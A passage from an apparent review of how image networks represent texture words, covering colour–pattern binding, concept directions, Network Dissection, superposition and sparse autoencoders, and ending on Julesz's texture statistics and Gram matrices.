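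The zebras in DTD's "striped" photographs could likewise raise the cosine between "striped" and "zebra".

### Pink dots and pink backgrounds

Even if a network separates colour from texture perfectly, it still has to record which colour belongs to which part of the pattern. For example, pink dots on white and white dots on pink have the same colours and the same texture. Researchers call this the *binding problem*.

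Wu, Timm and Maji (2020), in *Describing Textures using Natural Language*, tested this with a large set of texture descriptions. They showed each DTD image and its texture word to five people, who described the texture in at least five words of their own, usually as a list of phrases such as "spiralled, rounded, thick, light colour". After checking the answers, they had 24,697 descriptions of 5,369 images. They dropped all the "freckled" and "potholed" images because most showed faces or roads and people wrote little about the texture. The descriptions contained 22,435 different phrases, of which 655 were common enough to use in tests.

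They trained three models on these descriptions, each starting from a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet images. One was a classifier with an output for each of the 655 phrases. The other two placed images and text in a shared space, much as CLIP does. One of these learned from single phrases and the other from whole descriptions. The phrase-trained model appears to be the specialised model that Wu and Maji later compared with CLIP.

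The binding test used ten two-coloured textures, each recoloured with every ordered pair of eleven colours, which gave 1,100 images. For the query "pink dots", the correct images showed pink dots on any other colour, and the incorrect ones showed dots of another colour on pink. The score is the share of correct images among the top R results, where R is the number of correct images.

| What the model had to match | Classifier | Trained on phrases | Trained on descriptions | Guessing |
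|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the pattern ("pink dots") | 45.5% | 46.6% | 47.6% | 50% |
| Colour of the background | 59.8% | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| A colour and a pattern, against images with only one of them | 36.0% | 41.7% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Two colours, against images with only one of them | 26.8% | 27.5% | 21.6% | 5.3% |

The models could detect that an image contained both pink and dots, but not that the dots were the pink part. Their scores are also consistent with ranking images by the amount of pink. Dots usually cover less of the image than the background does, so this ranking would put pink backgrounds first. A model that used it would score below 50% on the colour of the dots and above 50% on the colour of the background, as all three models did. This evidence is weak because the scores for the colour of the pattern varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 20 points.

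The models' design may explain part of the failure. They average each channel over the whole image, which discards the positions that could link a colour to a dot. When a query isn't one of the 655 phrases, the classifier also averages the scores for the query's parts, so it may treat "pink dots" as "pink" plus "dots". Other parts of the original network could still contain the missing information.

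Directions have the same limitation. Adding the directions for "pink", "white" and "dotted" gives the same vector whether the dots are pink on white or white on pink. To represent the difference, a network needs something else, such as separate activations for each position or a direction for the combination "pink dots". Networks can learn to do this when the task requires it, as the small network trained on Elements did.

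*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) describes binding as a persistent bottleneck for models like CLIP, which can detect "red" and "car" separately without recording that the car is red. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), networks designed to divide a scene into objects are good at grouping regions but often have trouble matching complex textures with the right objects. That assessment is based on work from 2021, so newer designs may do better.

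Image generators have a related problem giving each object in an image its own colour. For *Auto-Comp* (2026), a program wrote 100,000 pairs of captions for each main test, had a model generate the images, and discarded those that failed automatic checks. With the simpler captions, 26,388 images of two coloured objects passed, but only 3,074 images of three did. *Auto-Comp* attributes the drop mainly to this colour problem. A car and its colour are easier to define than a pattern and its colour, so these figures don't show how well a 2026 model would handle pink dots.

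### Averaging out what isn't the concept

Researchers have tried several ways to find directions that mix fewer concepts together. The simplest is to calculate each direction differently. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that the weights of a good classifier are often a poor estimate of a concept's direction, because they also cancel signals that interfere with classification.

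Suppose stripes raise unit one by 1 and leave unit two unchanged, while brighter light raises both units equally, and the photographs in both sets vary in brightness. The best classifier subtracts unit two from unit one to cancel the effect of the light, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding stripes to a photograph moves the activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. If a class score depended only on unit two and rose with it, adding stripes would not change the score, yet a step along (1, −1) would always lower it. The TCAV score would be 0, which would wrongly suggest that stripes count against the class.

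Pahde and colleagues instead look for the pattern that best explains the activations, given the labels:

**h** = cov(**a**, t) / σ²

Here t is 1 for images with the concept and −1 for images without it. The term cov(**a**, t) measures how each activation varies with t, and σ² is the variance of t. With these labels, **h** points in the same direction as the difference of means. In the example, **h** is (1, 0) because the light averages out.

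Researchers measured the true direction of a feature by adding timestamps to photographs of skin, brightening X-rays of hands and changing single parts of artificial birds, then subtracting the activations before each change from those after it. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the direction found by an SVM, although the SVM was better at separating the images.

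The difference of means also did more than the SVM's direction to stop networks from using timestamps as a shortcut for diagnosing melanoma, but it lowered accuracy more on images without timestamps. The researchers retrained a ResNet-18 with a penalty for sensitivity to the timestamp's direction. Its accuracy on images that all had timestamps rose from 54% to 59% with the SVM's direction and to 73% with the difference of means. On images without timestamps, its accuracy fell from 84% to 82% with the SVM's direction and to 76% with the difference of means. The difference of means may therefore have removed something useful along with the timestamp.

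Averaging also does worse than an SVM when concepts tend to occur together. It cancels features that vary independently of the concept, such as lighting, but keeps those that tend to occur with it. In the toy network for red triangles, the difference of means was (1, 0.75). An SVM would find (1, 0), because it only has to separate the red triangles at (1, 1) from the nearest other objects, the blue and green triangles at (0, 1). Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

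### Forcing directions apart

Some of the same researchers took up that problem three years later. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start with the difference of means for every concept and then adjust all the directions together to minimise

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how badly the directions fit their own concepts. Each row of the matrix C is a direction of length one, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between every pair of directions. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes each direction's cosine with itself, and the second term adds up the squares of the remaining cosines. The constant α sets how much separation matters compared with fit.

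They tested the method on 40 attributes of celebrity faces and on artificial birds in which certain beaks usually came with certain tails. The directions became almost perfectly perpendicular. On average, they ranked images with a concept above images without it nearly as well as before, and slightly better for small values of α. But the ranking got worse for some concepts. Among the face attributes, it improved most for "pale skin" and declined for "young". When α was too large, performance dropped sharply, since the method could then produce almost any perpendicular directions.

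Changing images along the adjusted directions had fewer side effects. With the original direction for "necktie", an image generator also added moustaches and glasses to a face, whereas with the adjusted one it mainly added the necktie. In another test, a network had learned to use timestamps as a sign of blond hair, and white boxes often appeared in the same images as the timestamps. Removing the original timestamp direction greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, but removing the adjusted one left the network accurate with and without timestamps.

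These results are useful, but two perpendicular directions can still be entangled. Suppose the differences of means for "striped" and "banded" are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5. Turning each 15 degrees away from the other makes them perpendicular. The new "striped" direction is then 75 degrees from the old "banded" one, a cosine of 0.26. On average, banded photographs still score higher along it than other photographs, though the gap is about half as large as before.

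Fully separating "striped" from "banded" means turning the "striped" direction until it is perpendicular to the old "banded" direction. If the cosine between the two old directions is *c*, the cosine between the new and old "striped" directions is √(1 − *c*²). This is 0.87 when *c* is 0.5, but only 0.44 when *c* is 0.9. Separating near-synonyms therefore removes most of what the photographs for each word have in common, and the small remainder may depend heavily on noise in the examples.

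### Rebuilding the layer

A more drastic approach is to change the network. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace one of its normalisation layers, which keep activations within a steady range, with a module that gives each chosen concept its own axis. The module has two steps:

1. *Whitening* subtracts the average activations **μ** from an image's activations **z** and multiplies the result by a matrix W, giving W(**z** − **μ**). The researchers choose W so that the new activations all have the same variance and no correlation with one another.
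2. A rotation turns the space until images of the first concept lie as far as possible along the first axis, images of the second along the second axis, and so on. Rotating whitened activations leaves them uncorrelated.

Training alternates between the network's usual task and this alignment. A network already trained on its task needs only one more pass through the data. Chen and colleagues tried the module in four networks that classify scenes, using objects such as beds and airplanes as concepts. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original.

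One measure of separation is the average cosine between images of different concepts divided by the average cosine between images of the same concept. In a ResNet-18, whitening reduced this ratio from 0.94 to 0.35. Training the ordinary network to classify the concepts reduced it only to 0.85, so making concepts easy to classify doesn't make them perpendicular.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with concepts, because the measure compares the activations of images, whereas a CAV depends on differences between activations. In the two-unit layer from the earlier sections, the average activations for striped photographs, (4.5, 3), and random ones, (1.5, 2), have a cosine of 0.94, yet a straight line easily separates the two groups. The cosine is high mainly because both averages are far from zero in the same general direction. Subtracting **μ** removes that shared part, but a difference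 of means already cancels it.

An axis can also be separate from the other axes without representing the concept it is named after. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer, the images furthest along the "airplane" axis mostly showed something white or grey against blue. The "bed" axis picked out warm colours, so a photograph of a blue bed scored higher for "airplane" than for "bed". In deeper layers, the same photograph scored higher for "bed". The module can separate "airplane" from "bed" because both are on its list of concepts, but "blue" is not on the list, so nothing makes the module separate it from "airplane". A "striped" axis in an early layer could similarly represent black and white rather than stripes.

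### Finding the network's structure or imposing ours

Concept whitening changes the network, so a clean "striped" axis afterwards isn't evidence that the original network had one. Erogullari and colleagues don't change the network, but their method would make almost any set of directions perpendicular if the layer had enough dimensions. In the extreme case, the fully linked version of Elements, the same images show red objects and triangles, so they can't determine which of two perpendicular directions should be "red" and which "triangle".

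A better way to find out whether the network separates two textures is to measure the effect of each directly, as Pahde and colleagues did with timestamps. A researcher could draw stripes on a plain shirt, record how the activations change, and do the same with bands, dots and red dye. If stripes and red dye changed the activations in nearly perpendicular directions, a method that separated the two would be recovering a distinction already present in the network. If stripes and bands changed them in nearly the same direction, separating those two would impose a distinction that the network lacks.

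People might not make this distinction either. Some texture words include others, so a good direction for "dotted" should respond to polka dots, and making it unrelated to the polka-dot direction would make it less accurate.

Chen and colleagues concede that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest separating groups of related concepts from each other but letting concepts within a group overlap. Erogullari and colleagues' method can give each pair of concepts its own weight, so a researcher could require "striped" to be separated from "red" but allow more overlap between "striped" and "banded".

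Researchers still have to choose the groups. For texture words, the eleven clusters that Bhushan and colleagues found in 1997 would be an obvious starting point. But if researchers built those clusters into the method, finding them in the results would no longer be evidence that the network groups textures as people do.

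## Do single units or sparse features stand for texture words?

A concept activation vector can draw on every unit in a layer. A network could instead have one unit for "striped", another for "dotted" and so on, which would let researchers find the textures without training a classifier. Bau and colleagues looked for such units with Network Dissection, the method they built Broden for.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

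For each unit in a convolutional layer, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all images and positions together.
3. Enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the image, and mark the area where it exceeds the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area with the area that has each concept's label.
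5. Give the unit the label that fits best, if the fit is good enough.

The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked, labelled or both)

Both areas are totals over many images, so each unit has one IoU per concept. A unit counts as a detector for the concept with its highest IoU, provided that IoU is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues describe a layer by counting the different concepts that have at least one detector.

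For texture words, the totals include only images with a texture label, so a unit could respond strongly to bookshelves in Broden's photographs of rooms without lowering its IoU for "striped".

### A stripe detector that misses most stripes

Because Broden's texture labels cover whole images, a unit can pass the IoU threshold of 0.04 while missing nearly all of the area labeled with a texture. Suppose a unit responds on 5% of the area of the striped images and to no other texture. The overlap is 5% of the striped area and the union is all of it, so the IoU is 0.05 and the unit counts as a stripe detector.

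The unit could still pass if it also responded to other textures. With 120 striped images and 5,520 other DTD images, all the same size, 5% of the striped area equals 6 images. If the unit also responds on 0.5% of the rest, that adds 27.6 images, and the IoU is 6 / (120 + 27.6) ≈ 0.041, which still passes. Yet stripes make up only 18% of the area that activates the unit (6 / 33.6).

Passing is a reason to study the unit in the example further, but a long way from showing that it represents "striped". The unit responds ten times as often on stripes as on other textures, so it is far from random. By comparison, a unit that responded on 0.5% of every texture would have an IoU of 0.6 / 147.6 ≈ 0.004.

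### What people saw in the texture units

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the original paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked the labels against human judgement. They used an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. For an earlier project, people had written a short phrase describing the image patches that activated each unit most. A unit counted as interpretable if new raters accepted its description.

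Raters then saw fifteen images, with the regions that most strongly activated the unit highlighted, and either the human phrase or the Network Dissection label. They voted on whether the words described most of the regions, without knowing where the words came from.

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
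| Texture units among these | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Human phrases accepted, texture units | 68% | 81% | 83% | 81% | 96% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted, texture units | 26% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 39% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted, all interpretable units | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Texture units make up about a fifth of each of the first four layers but only 9% of the fifth, where 114 units respond to objects. Across all five layers, raters accepted about 48% of Network Dissection's labels for texture units and about 65% of its labels for object units. They accepted about 82% of the human phrases for the same texture units.

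The gap between 48% and 82% suggests that these units usually respond to something people can recognise and describe, but Broden often lacks the right word for it. Bau and colleagues make a similar point about the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of the interpretable units. Network Dissection labelled one fourth-layer unit "chequered" where people had written "windows", and another "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". The table is therefore good evidence that single units respond to textures, but much weaker evidence that they respond to the textures in DTD's list.

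A unit's texture label can also be temporary. Zhou and colleagues further trained an ImageNet network on scenes and labelled its units during this training. One unit began as a detector for white dogs, was then labelled "white" and later "crystalline", and ended as a detector for waterfalls. "Crystalline" was presumably just the closest label for a unit that was still changing.

The number of texture detectors also depends on the training task. Networks that learned without human labels, for instance by solving image puzzles or tracking moving patches in videos, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Networks trained to name scenes had more object detectors. A count of texture units in one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to the number in another with the same design.

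### Units compared with random directions

Earlier researchers had reported that the images that most activated a random mixture of units looked as coherent as those that most activated a single unit. If so, almost any direction in the layer could be labeled, and a label on a single unit would mean little.

Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. They then repeated Network Dissection. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. With smaller rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation grew.

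The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it. When the researchers retrained the layers above, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. So the single units match human concepts much better than arbitrary directions do, even though both carry the same information.

The test counts all of Broden's concepts together, so the results for texture words may be better or worse than the overall result. Random directions are also a much weaker baseline than a CAV for "striped" would be.

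#### Why units might be special

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) connects the result to ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a layer's weighted sums for an image are (3, −3), which ReLU turns into (3, 0). Swapping the two units gives (0, 3) whether the swap comes before or after ReLU. But the order matters when the space is rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise. Rotating first gives (3, 3), which ReLU doesn't change, while applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (0, 3).

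ReLU acts on each unit separately. Godfrey and colleagues prove that an invertible linear transformation gives the same result before or after ReLU only if it reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. Just after ReLU, the units therefore differ from other directions in a way that training can use.

They repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation reduced the share of interpretable units, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 without ReLU at the end of each block, rotation didn't change the share. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function at the end of each block, rotation slightly increased it. The last two networks had far fewer interpretable units even before rotation.

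It is therefore reasonable to look for a "striped" unit in a layer that follows ReLU, but much less reasonable to look for one elsewhere. This probably applies to transformers, because the vectors they pass from layer to layer don't go through a function like ReLU.

### Freiesleben's objections

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, accepts that networks may learn some human concepts but doubts that they store them in single units. For a unit to represent a concept, he requires that it be active when the concept is present and that removing it take away what the concept contributes to the network's predictions. These conditions are close to Harding's criteria of information and use.

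On the first condition, he finds Network Dissection's numbers unimpressive. The best examples have an IoU of about 0.3, and nobody explains why 0.04 should be enough to call a unit a detector. Even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units meet that threshold, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Some concepts match many units, and "airplane" matches 37.

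Zhou and colleagues report that using a different threshold changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of the networks much the same. That is enough to compare networks, which was their main purpose, but it doesn't justify calling a particular unit a stripe detector.

The 0.5% cut-off also keeps the IoU low for common concepts. A unit's marked area is only 0.5% of the dataset, so if a concept covers 5% of the dataset, the IoU can't exceed 0.1. This doesn't explain low IoUs for textures. Broden has about 140 images per texture word out of more than 60,000, or about 0.2%, so a nearly perfect stripe unit could have an IoU close to 1.

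For the second condition, Freiesleben cites a 2018 follow-up in which Zhou's team removed units from networks. He reports that this had little effect on overall performance, and that performance on single classes fell by around 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably only slightly affect how well ResNet recognises airplanes.

That inference is doubtful. If 37 units carry roughly the same information, removing one should change little, even though removing all of them could change a great deal. Removing them together would settle the question. In the nearest experiment for textures, Islam and colleagues switched off 300 texture units at once, but this doesn't show whether a network needs the units that Network Dissection labels "striped".

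### How many units does a texture word take?

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, give a simpler reason to doubt that each concept has its own unit. A layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts to represent. For example, AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, while Broden has 1,197 concepts.

They trained a linear classifier for each concept, using each unit's average activation over the image. They then kept only the units with the largest weights, positive or negative, and trained a new classifier on those alone. They varied the number of units kept from 1 to 128 to see how many each concept needed.

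In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, using more than about 50 units did not improve classifiers' accuracy for most categories of concept. For scenes, about 15 units were enough to come close to the best accuracy. Fong and Vedaldi also had classifiers outline concepts within an image, which took 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. They left textures out of that test because texture labels cover whole images.

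A classifier therefore probably needs dozens of units, or roughly a fifth of the layer, to recognise a texture word as well as it can. This estimate is rough because the figure of 50 units applies to most of the categories, not to textures in particular. Combinations of units also did better on average than the best single unit in every category, and up to four times as well for some colours.

Fong and Vedaldi's comparison with single units is fairer than the one in Network Dissection. For the outlining test, they chose the best unit on one set of images and measured its IoU on another. Network Dissection used the same images for both, which favours units that match a concept partly by luck.

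#### Fifty pieces or fifty copies

The result could arise because every unit carries the same weak signal about stripes, mixed with its own independent noise, so the network may not be building "striped" out of fifty different components. Suppose the average activations for striped and other images differ by half a standard deviation in each unit. One unit can then classify 60% of the images correctly. Adding up *n* such units increases the separation by a factor of √*n*, so 16 units classify 84% correctly and 50 units classify 96% correctly.

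In that case, the layer contains fifty poor stripe detectors and no ingredients. If the units are copies, any 50 of them should do about as well as any other 50, and the same units should respond to thin stripes, wide stripes and zebras. If they are ingredients, some should respond only to certain kinds of stripe.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that many units help recognise several concepts. A unit with a large weight for "striped" may have large weights for "lined" and "zebra" too, so switching it off would affect all three.

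### More features than units

If a layer stores more features than it has units, we would expect units to respond to several things. Researchers call this way of storing features *superposition*. Here, a feature is a direction in the activation space, and the layer's activations are a sum of the directions of the features present.

A layer with two units can hold three features in this way if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

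- striped: (1, 0)
- dotted: (−0.5, 0.87)
- woven: (−0.5, −0.87)

Stripes raise the first unit's activation, while dots and weaves lower it. Dots raise the second unit's activation, and weaves lower it. Neither unit stands for "dotted" alone, but their activations together distinguish the three textures. A plain striped image gives the activations (1, 0), which score 1 along the "striped" direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only "striped".

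The arrangement fails when too many features occur together. An image with dots and a weave gives (−1, 0), which scores 0.5 along each of their two directions, so both are detectable at half strength. An image with all three textures gives (0, 0), so none of them can be detected. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. Textures might qualify, since few objects are striped, dotted and woven at once.

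*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) states that superposition makes a network's own units fundamentally uninterpretable. That seems too strong for layers that follow ReLU, given the results of the rotation test. Some units in a layer could respond fairly cleanly to one texture while the layer stores many other features as mixtures.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

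If superposition is real, one could try to recover the features without deciding beforehand what they are. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

**z** = f(W**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + **c**

Here **z** lists how active each feature is, the vectors **d** are the features' directions, and **b** and **c** are constants. The function f sets most of the entries of **z** to zero. Training adjusts W, the directions and the constants to reduce

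‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first part of the training loss measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations, and the second penalises it for using many features. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit, such as 32 active features per image.

Unlike a CAV, which starts from a word such as "striped", an SAE is trained only on activations, so a researcher has to find out afterwards whether any of its features corresponds to that word.

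#### Ways to miss a texture

The penalty can favour features that don't match words, even if the network has a direction for each word. In the two-unit layer above, dotted, woven cloth has activations of (−1, 0). The SAE can rebuild these with two features, one along the "dotted" direction and one along the "woven" direction, each with a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also rebuild them with a single feature along (−1, 0), for a penalty of λ. If such cloth is common in the training photographs, training may therefore produce a feature for dotted, woven cloth, which corresponds to neither word.

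*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) calls this feature composition and lists two other common problems. In *feature splitting*, several narrow features each represent part of one concept. Thin stripes and wide stripes might each have their own feature, especially if the SAE has many features. In *feature absorption*, a general feature doesn't activate on some examples of its concept because more specific features cover them. A "striped" feature might stay inactive for zebras because a "zebra" feature already accounts for their stripes.

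### A test with striped birds

Klotz and colleagues came closest to testing texture words when they compared SAE features with human labels. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the vectors that CLIP and DINOv2 produce for whole images, using bird photographs and everyday scenes. People had labelled the birds with 312 attributes, including bill shapes, colours and patterns such as a striped breast.

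#### Matching features to labels

They treated each feature as either active or inactive and measured its agreement with each attribute by the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of images activating the feature that have the attribute, and recall is the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature. Because an attribute can be split across several features, Klotz and colleagues also let up to three features together represent one attribute.

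Suppose there are 100 striped birds. One feature is active for 60 of them and for no other birds, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. A second feature is active for the other 40 and for 10 unstriped birds. Together, the two features cover all 100 striped birds and 10 unstriped ones, which raises the F1 to 0.95.

This counts an attribute as present if any of its features is active. It can therefore detect stripes when thin and wide stripes have separate features. It can't handle the example that Klotz and colleagues give, in which "striped belly" splits into one feature for stripes and another for the belly, because both features would have to be active at once.

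In all four kinds of SAE, groups of features matched the attributes better than single features did. For one SAE, the researchers allowed up to 20 features per attribute. Half of the bird attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten.

#### The baselines

A large set of features is likely to contain at least one that matches a word by luck. If each feature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching "striped" by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 23% with 256 features and 98% with 4,096. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

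The trained SAEs did clearly better than untrained ones and random activations. In one kind of SAE trained on the everyday scenes, groups of features scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline with 256 features and 0.40 above it with 2,048. Scores for the bird attributes were lower. All the SAEs scored well below linear classifiers trained directly on the labels, so CLIP's vectors contain more information about the attributes than the SAE features recover.

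#### Editing one attribute

A feature that appears to stand for "striped breast" might instead respond to the species that tend to have one. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to change a single attribute in a photograph while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. This produced 2,933 usable pairs of original and edited photographs, covering 43 attributes. If the features stand for the attributes, changing a solid breast to a spotted one should switch on the features for "spotted" and switch off those for "solid".

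The trained SAEs passed this test much more often than the baselines, which scored close to zero. But more features didn't always help. With one popular kind of SAE, the match with the bird labels improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edited photographs peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. A larger SAE can evidently find features that correlate with an attribute in ordinary photographs but don't respond as they should when only that attribute changes.

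On average, the edits also switched on or off about one in five of the matches for attributes they were not meant to change. Klotz and colleagues consider this rate low, but it is high for anyone who wants a feature that responds only to stripes. The editing model may have caused some of these unintended changes, since about a tenth of the bird pairs that passed an automatic check then failed human inspection.

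#### Stripes in particular

The scores are averages over all the attributes, so they don't show how well the features match "striped". The only evidence on stripes is a set of four photographs, the ones that most activated the features matched to "striped breast" in an SAE with 256 features. All four appeared to show a striped breast, although one showed the pattern only partly and another had the wrong human label.

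In a similar set for orange upper parts, three of the four birds were orange underneath instead, so the features had captured the colour but not its place on the body. Features for "striped breast" could have the same fault and respond to stripes anywhere on the bird. None of the four birds was correct for purple underparts, which are rare in the photographs.

### Do trained features beat random ones?

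In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used tougher baselines than an untrained SAE. They fixed one part of the SAE at random values and trained the rest. In one version, the directions **d** stayed random, but the SAE could still learn when to activate them.

These partly random SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones on the usual tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model could explain their features, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the network's output.

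The main experiments used language models, so the result may not carry over to textures, but it does reveal a gap in the bird experiment. Klotz and colleagues show that a trained SAE outperforms an untrained one, but an SAE with random directions that had learned when to use them might match their bird labels nearly as well.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

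Texture words could have this problem. Stripes are common in ordinary photographs, but "cobwebbed" or "gauzy" surfaces are rare, so an SAE trained on such photographs might never learn a feature for them. The failure with purple underparts fits this pattern. If an SAE has no "gauzy" feature, that is only weak evidence that the network lacks one.

#### Scores that disagree

Researchers often evaluate vision SAEs without concept labels, and the choice of score then matters a lot. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs on vectors for individual image patches, varying the network, dataset and kind of SAE. To test whether the features were understandable, they used a captioning program to describe each part of an image, including its texture, and gave the captions and activations to a language model. They used the model to generate a possible explanation of what each feature responds to, then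 to predict the feature's activations in new images from that explanation.

The SAEs explained between 89% and 99% of the variance in the activations. But the average correlation between predicted and real activations was only 0.02 to 0.43, and it was not closely related to any of the other standard scores. Either most of the features don't stand for anything that a short description can capture, or the captions leave out too much information. The second explanation may apply especially to textures, since a phrase such as "brown rough surface" fits several of DTD's words.

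Images that were easy for the language model to predict also tended to be easy for 16 people, with a moderate correlation of 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The comparison covered only two features, "branches" and "water".

Chiaburu and colleagues say the evidence is inconclusive on whether SAE features are more understandable than single units, with studies on both sides. The bird experiment doesn't help answer this question because its baselines don't include the network's own units.

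### Would another training run find the same features?

An SAE's training starts from random values, so a "striped" feature might appear in one run but not in another. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which the features depended heavily on the starting values. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". Two SAEs can rebuild the activations equally well with different features. In the earlier example of the dotted, woven cloth, one run might learn separate features for dots and weaves, and another a single feature for the cloth.

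Single units depend on the network's training run, though not on an SAE. Zhou and colleagues trained the same AlexNet design three more times from different starting weights and found similar numbers of detectors each time. The totals could match even if one network had three units for "striped" and another had none.

Godfrey and colleagues compared the units more directly by joining the early layers of one small convolutional network to the later layers of another, which had learned the same task from different starting weights. When they allowed only reordering and rescaling of the units between the two parts, the joined network lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. When they allowed any linear mixture of units, it lost almost no accuracy. The units in the two networks therefore correspond to some extent, but part of what the networks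 share appears only in combinations of units.

### Testing the words themselves

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of single units, SAE features and CAVs on DTD's 47 words. Some recent work uses similar methods on other concepts. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, trained one SAE on CLIP's vectors for image patches and another on its vectors for whole images, then learned which patch features make up each whole-image feature. They checked these links against a list of the parts each animal or object has. The better version had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for links based on which features tend to occur together.

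The same design could test whether a whole-image feature for zebras depends on a patch feature for stripes, though the labels would have to mark where the stripes are.

A fair comparison on DTD would use half of the images to choose the best unit, the best SAE feature and the best of an equally large set of random directions for each word, then score them all on the other half. The word's CAV would show how much information a linear classifier can recover. Because a texture may be split across several features, the test should also compare small groups of features with equally small groups of units. Repeating the test with a second SAE would show whether the same features reappear, and testing "striped" features on "lined" and "banded" photographs would show whether they respond only to striped textures or also to similar ones.

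## Is a texture better described by a direction, a region or correlations between channels?

A single direction can represent "striped" only if striped photographs lie further along it than other photographs do. But striped photographs may form several clusters with other photographs between them, in which case a region with a curved boundary would describe the word better. Stripes may also depend on correlations between channels, meaning which ones respond together at the same place, and the strength of each channel alone doesn't record this. This last possibility comes from an idea about human vision that predates modern neural networks.

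### Julesz's hypothesis

In 1962, the vision researcher Bela Julesz proposed that people tell textures apart by their statistics. On this view, a texture is a random process that can produce many different images, and a photograph is one sample from it. Two patches of the same fur differ at nearly every pixel but look alike because their statistics match.

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, give a later, more formal version. It holds that there is a list of measurements φ₁, …, φ_K such that people can't distinguish two texture processes P and Q exactly when

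E_P[φₖ(X)] = E_Q[φₖ(X)] for every k

Here X is an image from the process and E is the average over all such images.

Half the pixels are black in both vertical black and white stripes and random black and white dots, so the share of black pixels can't distinguish them. But a pixel in the stripes always matches the one directly below it, while a pixel in the random dots does so only half the time. How often a pixel matches the one below it is a second-order statistic, because it involves pairs of pixels.

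Julesz conjectured that low-order statistics like these would be enough. His later work led to the idea of "textons", small elements such as line ends and crossings. Cimpoi and colleagues describe textons as the basis for telling textures apart at a glance. Other researchers kept the statistics but computed them from more complex features instead of pixels, and eventually from neural network activations.

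### Gram matrices

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a texture by the correlations between channels in a network trained on objects. For each layer they computed a *Gram matrix*, a table with one row and one column per channel:

G_ij = Σₖ F_ik F_jk

F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k. The matrix entry for channels i and j is large when both respond strongly at the same positions. Each entry sums over all positions, so the matrix doesn't record where in the image the channels responded together.

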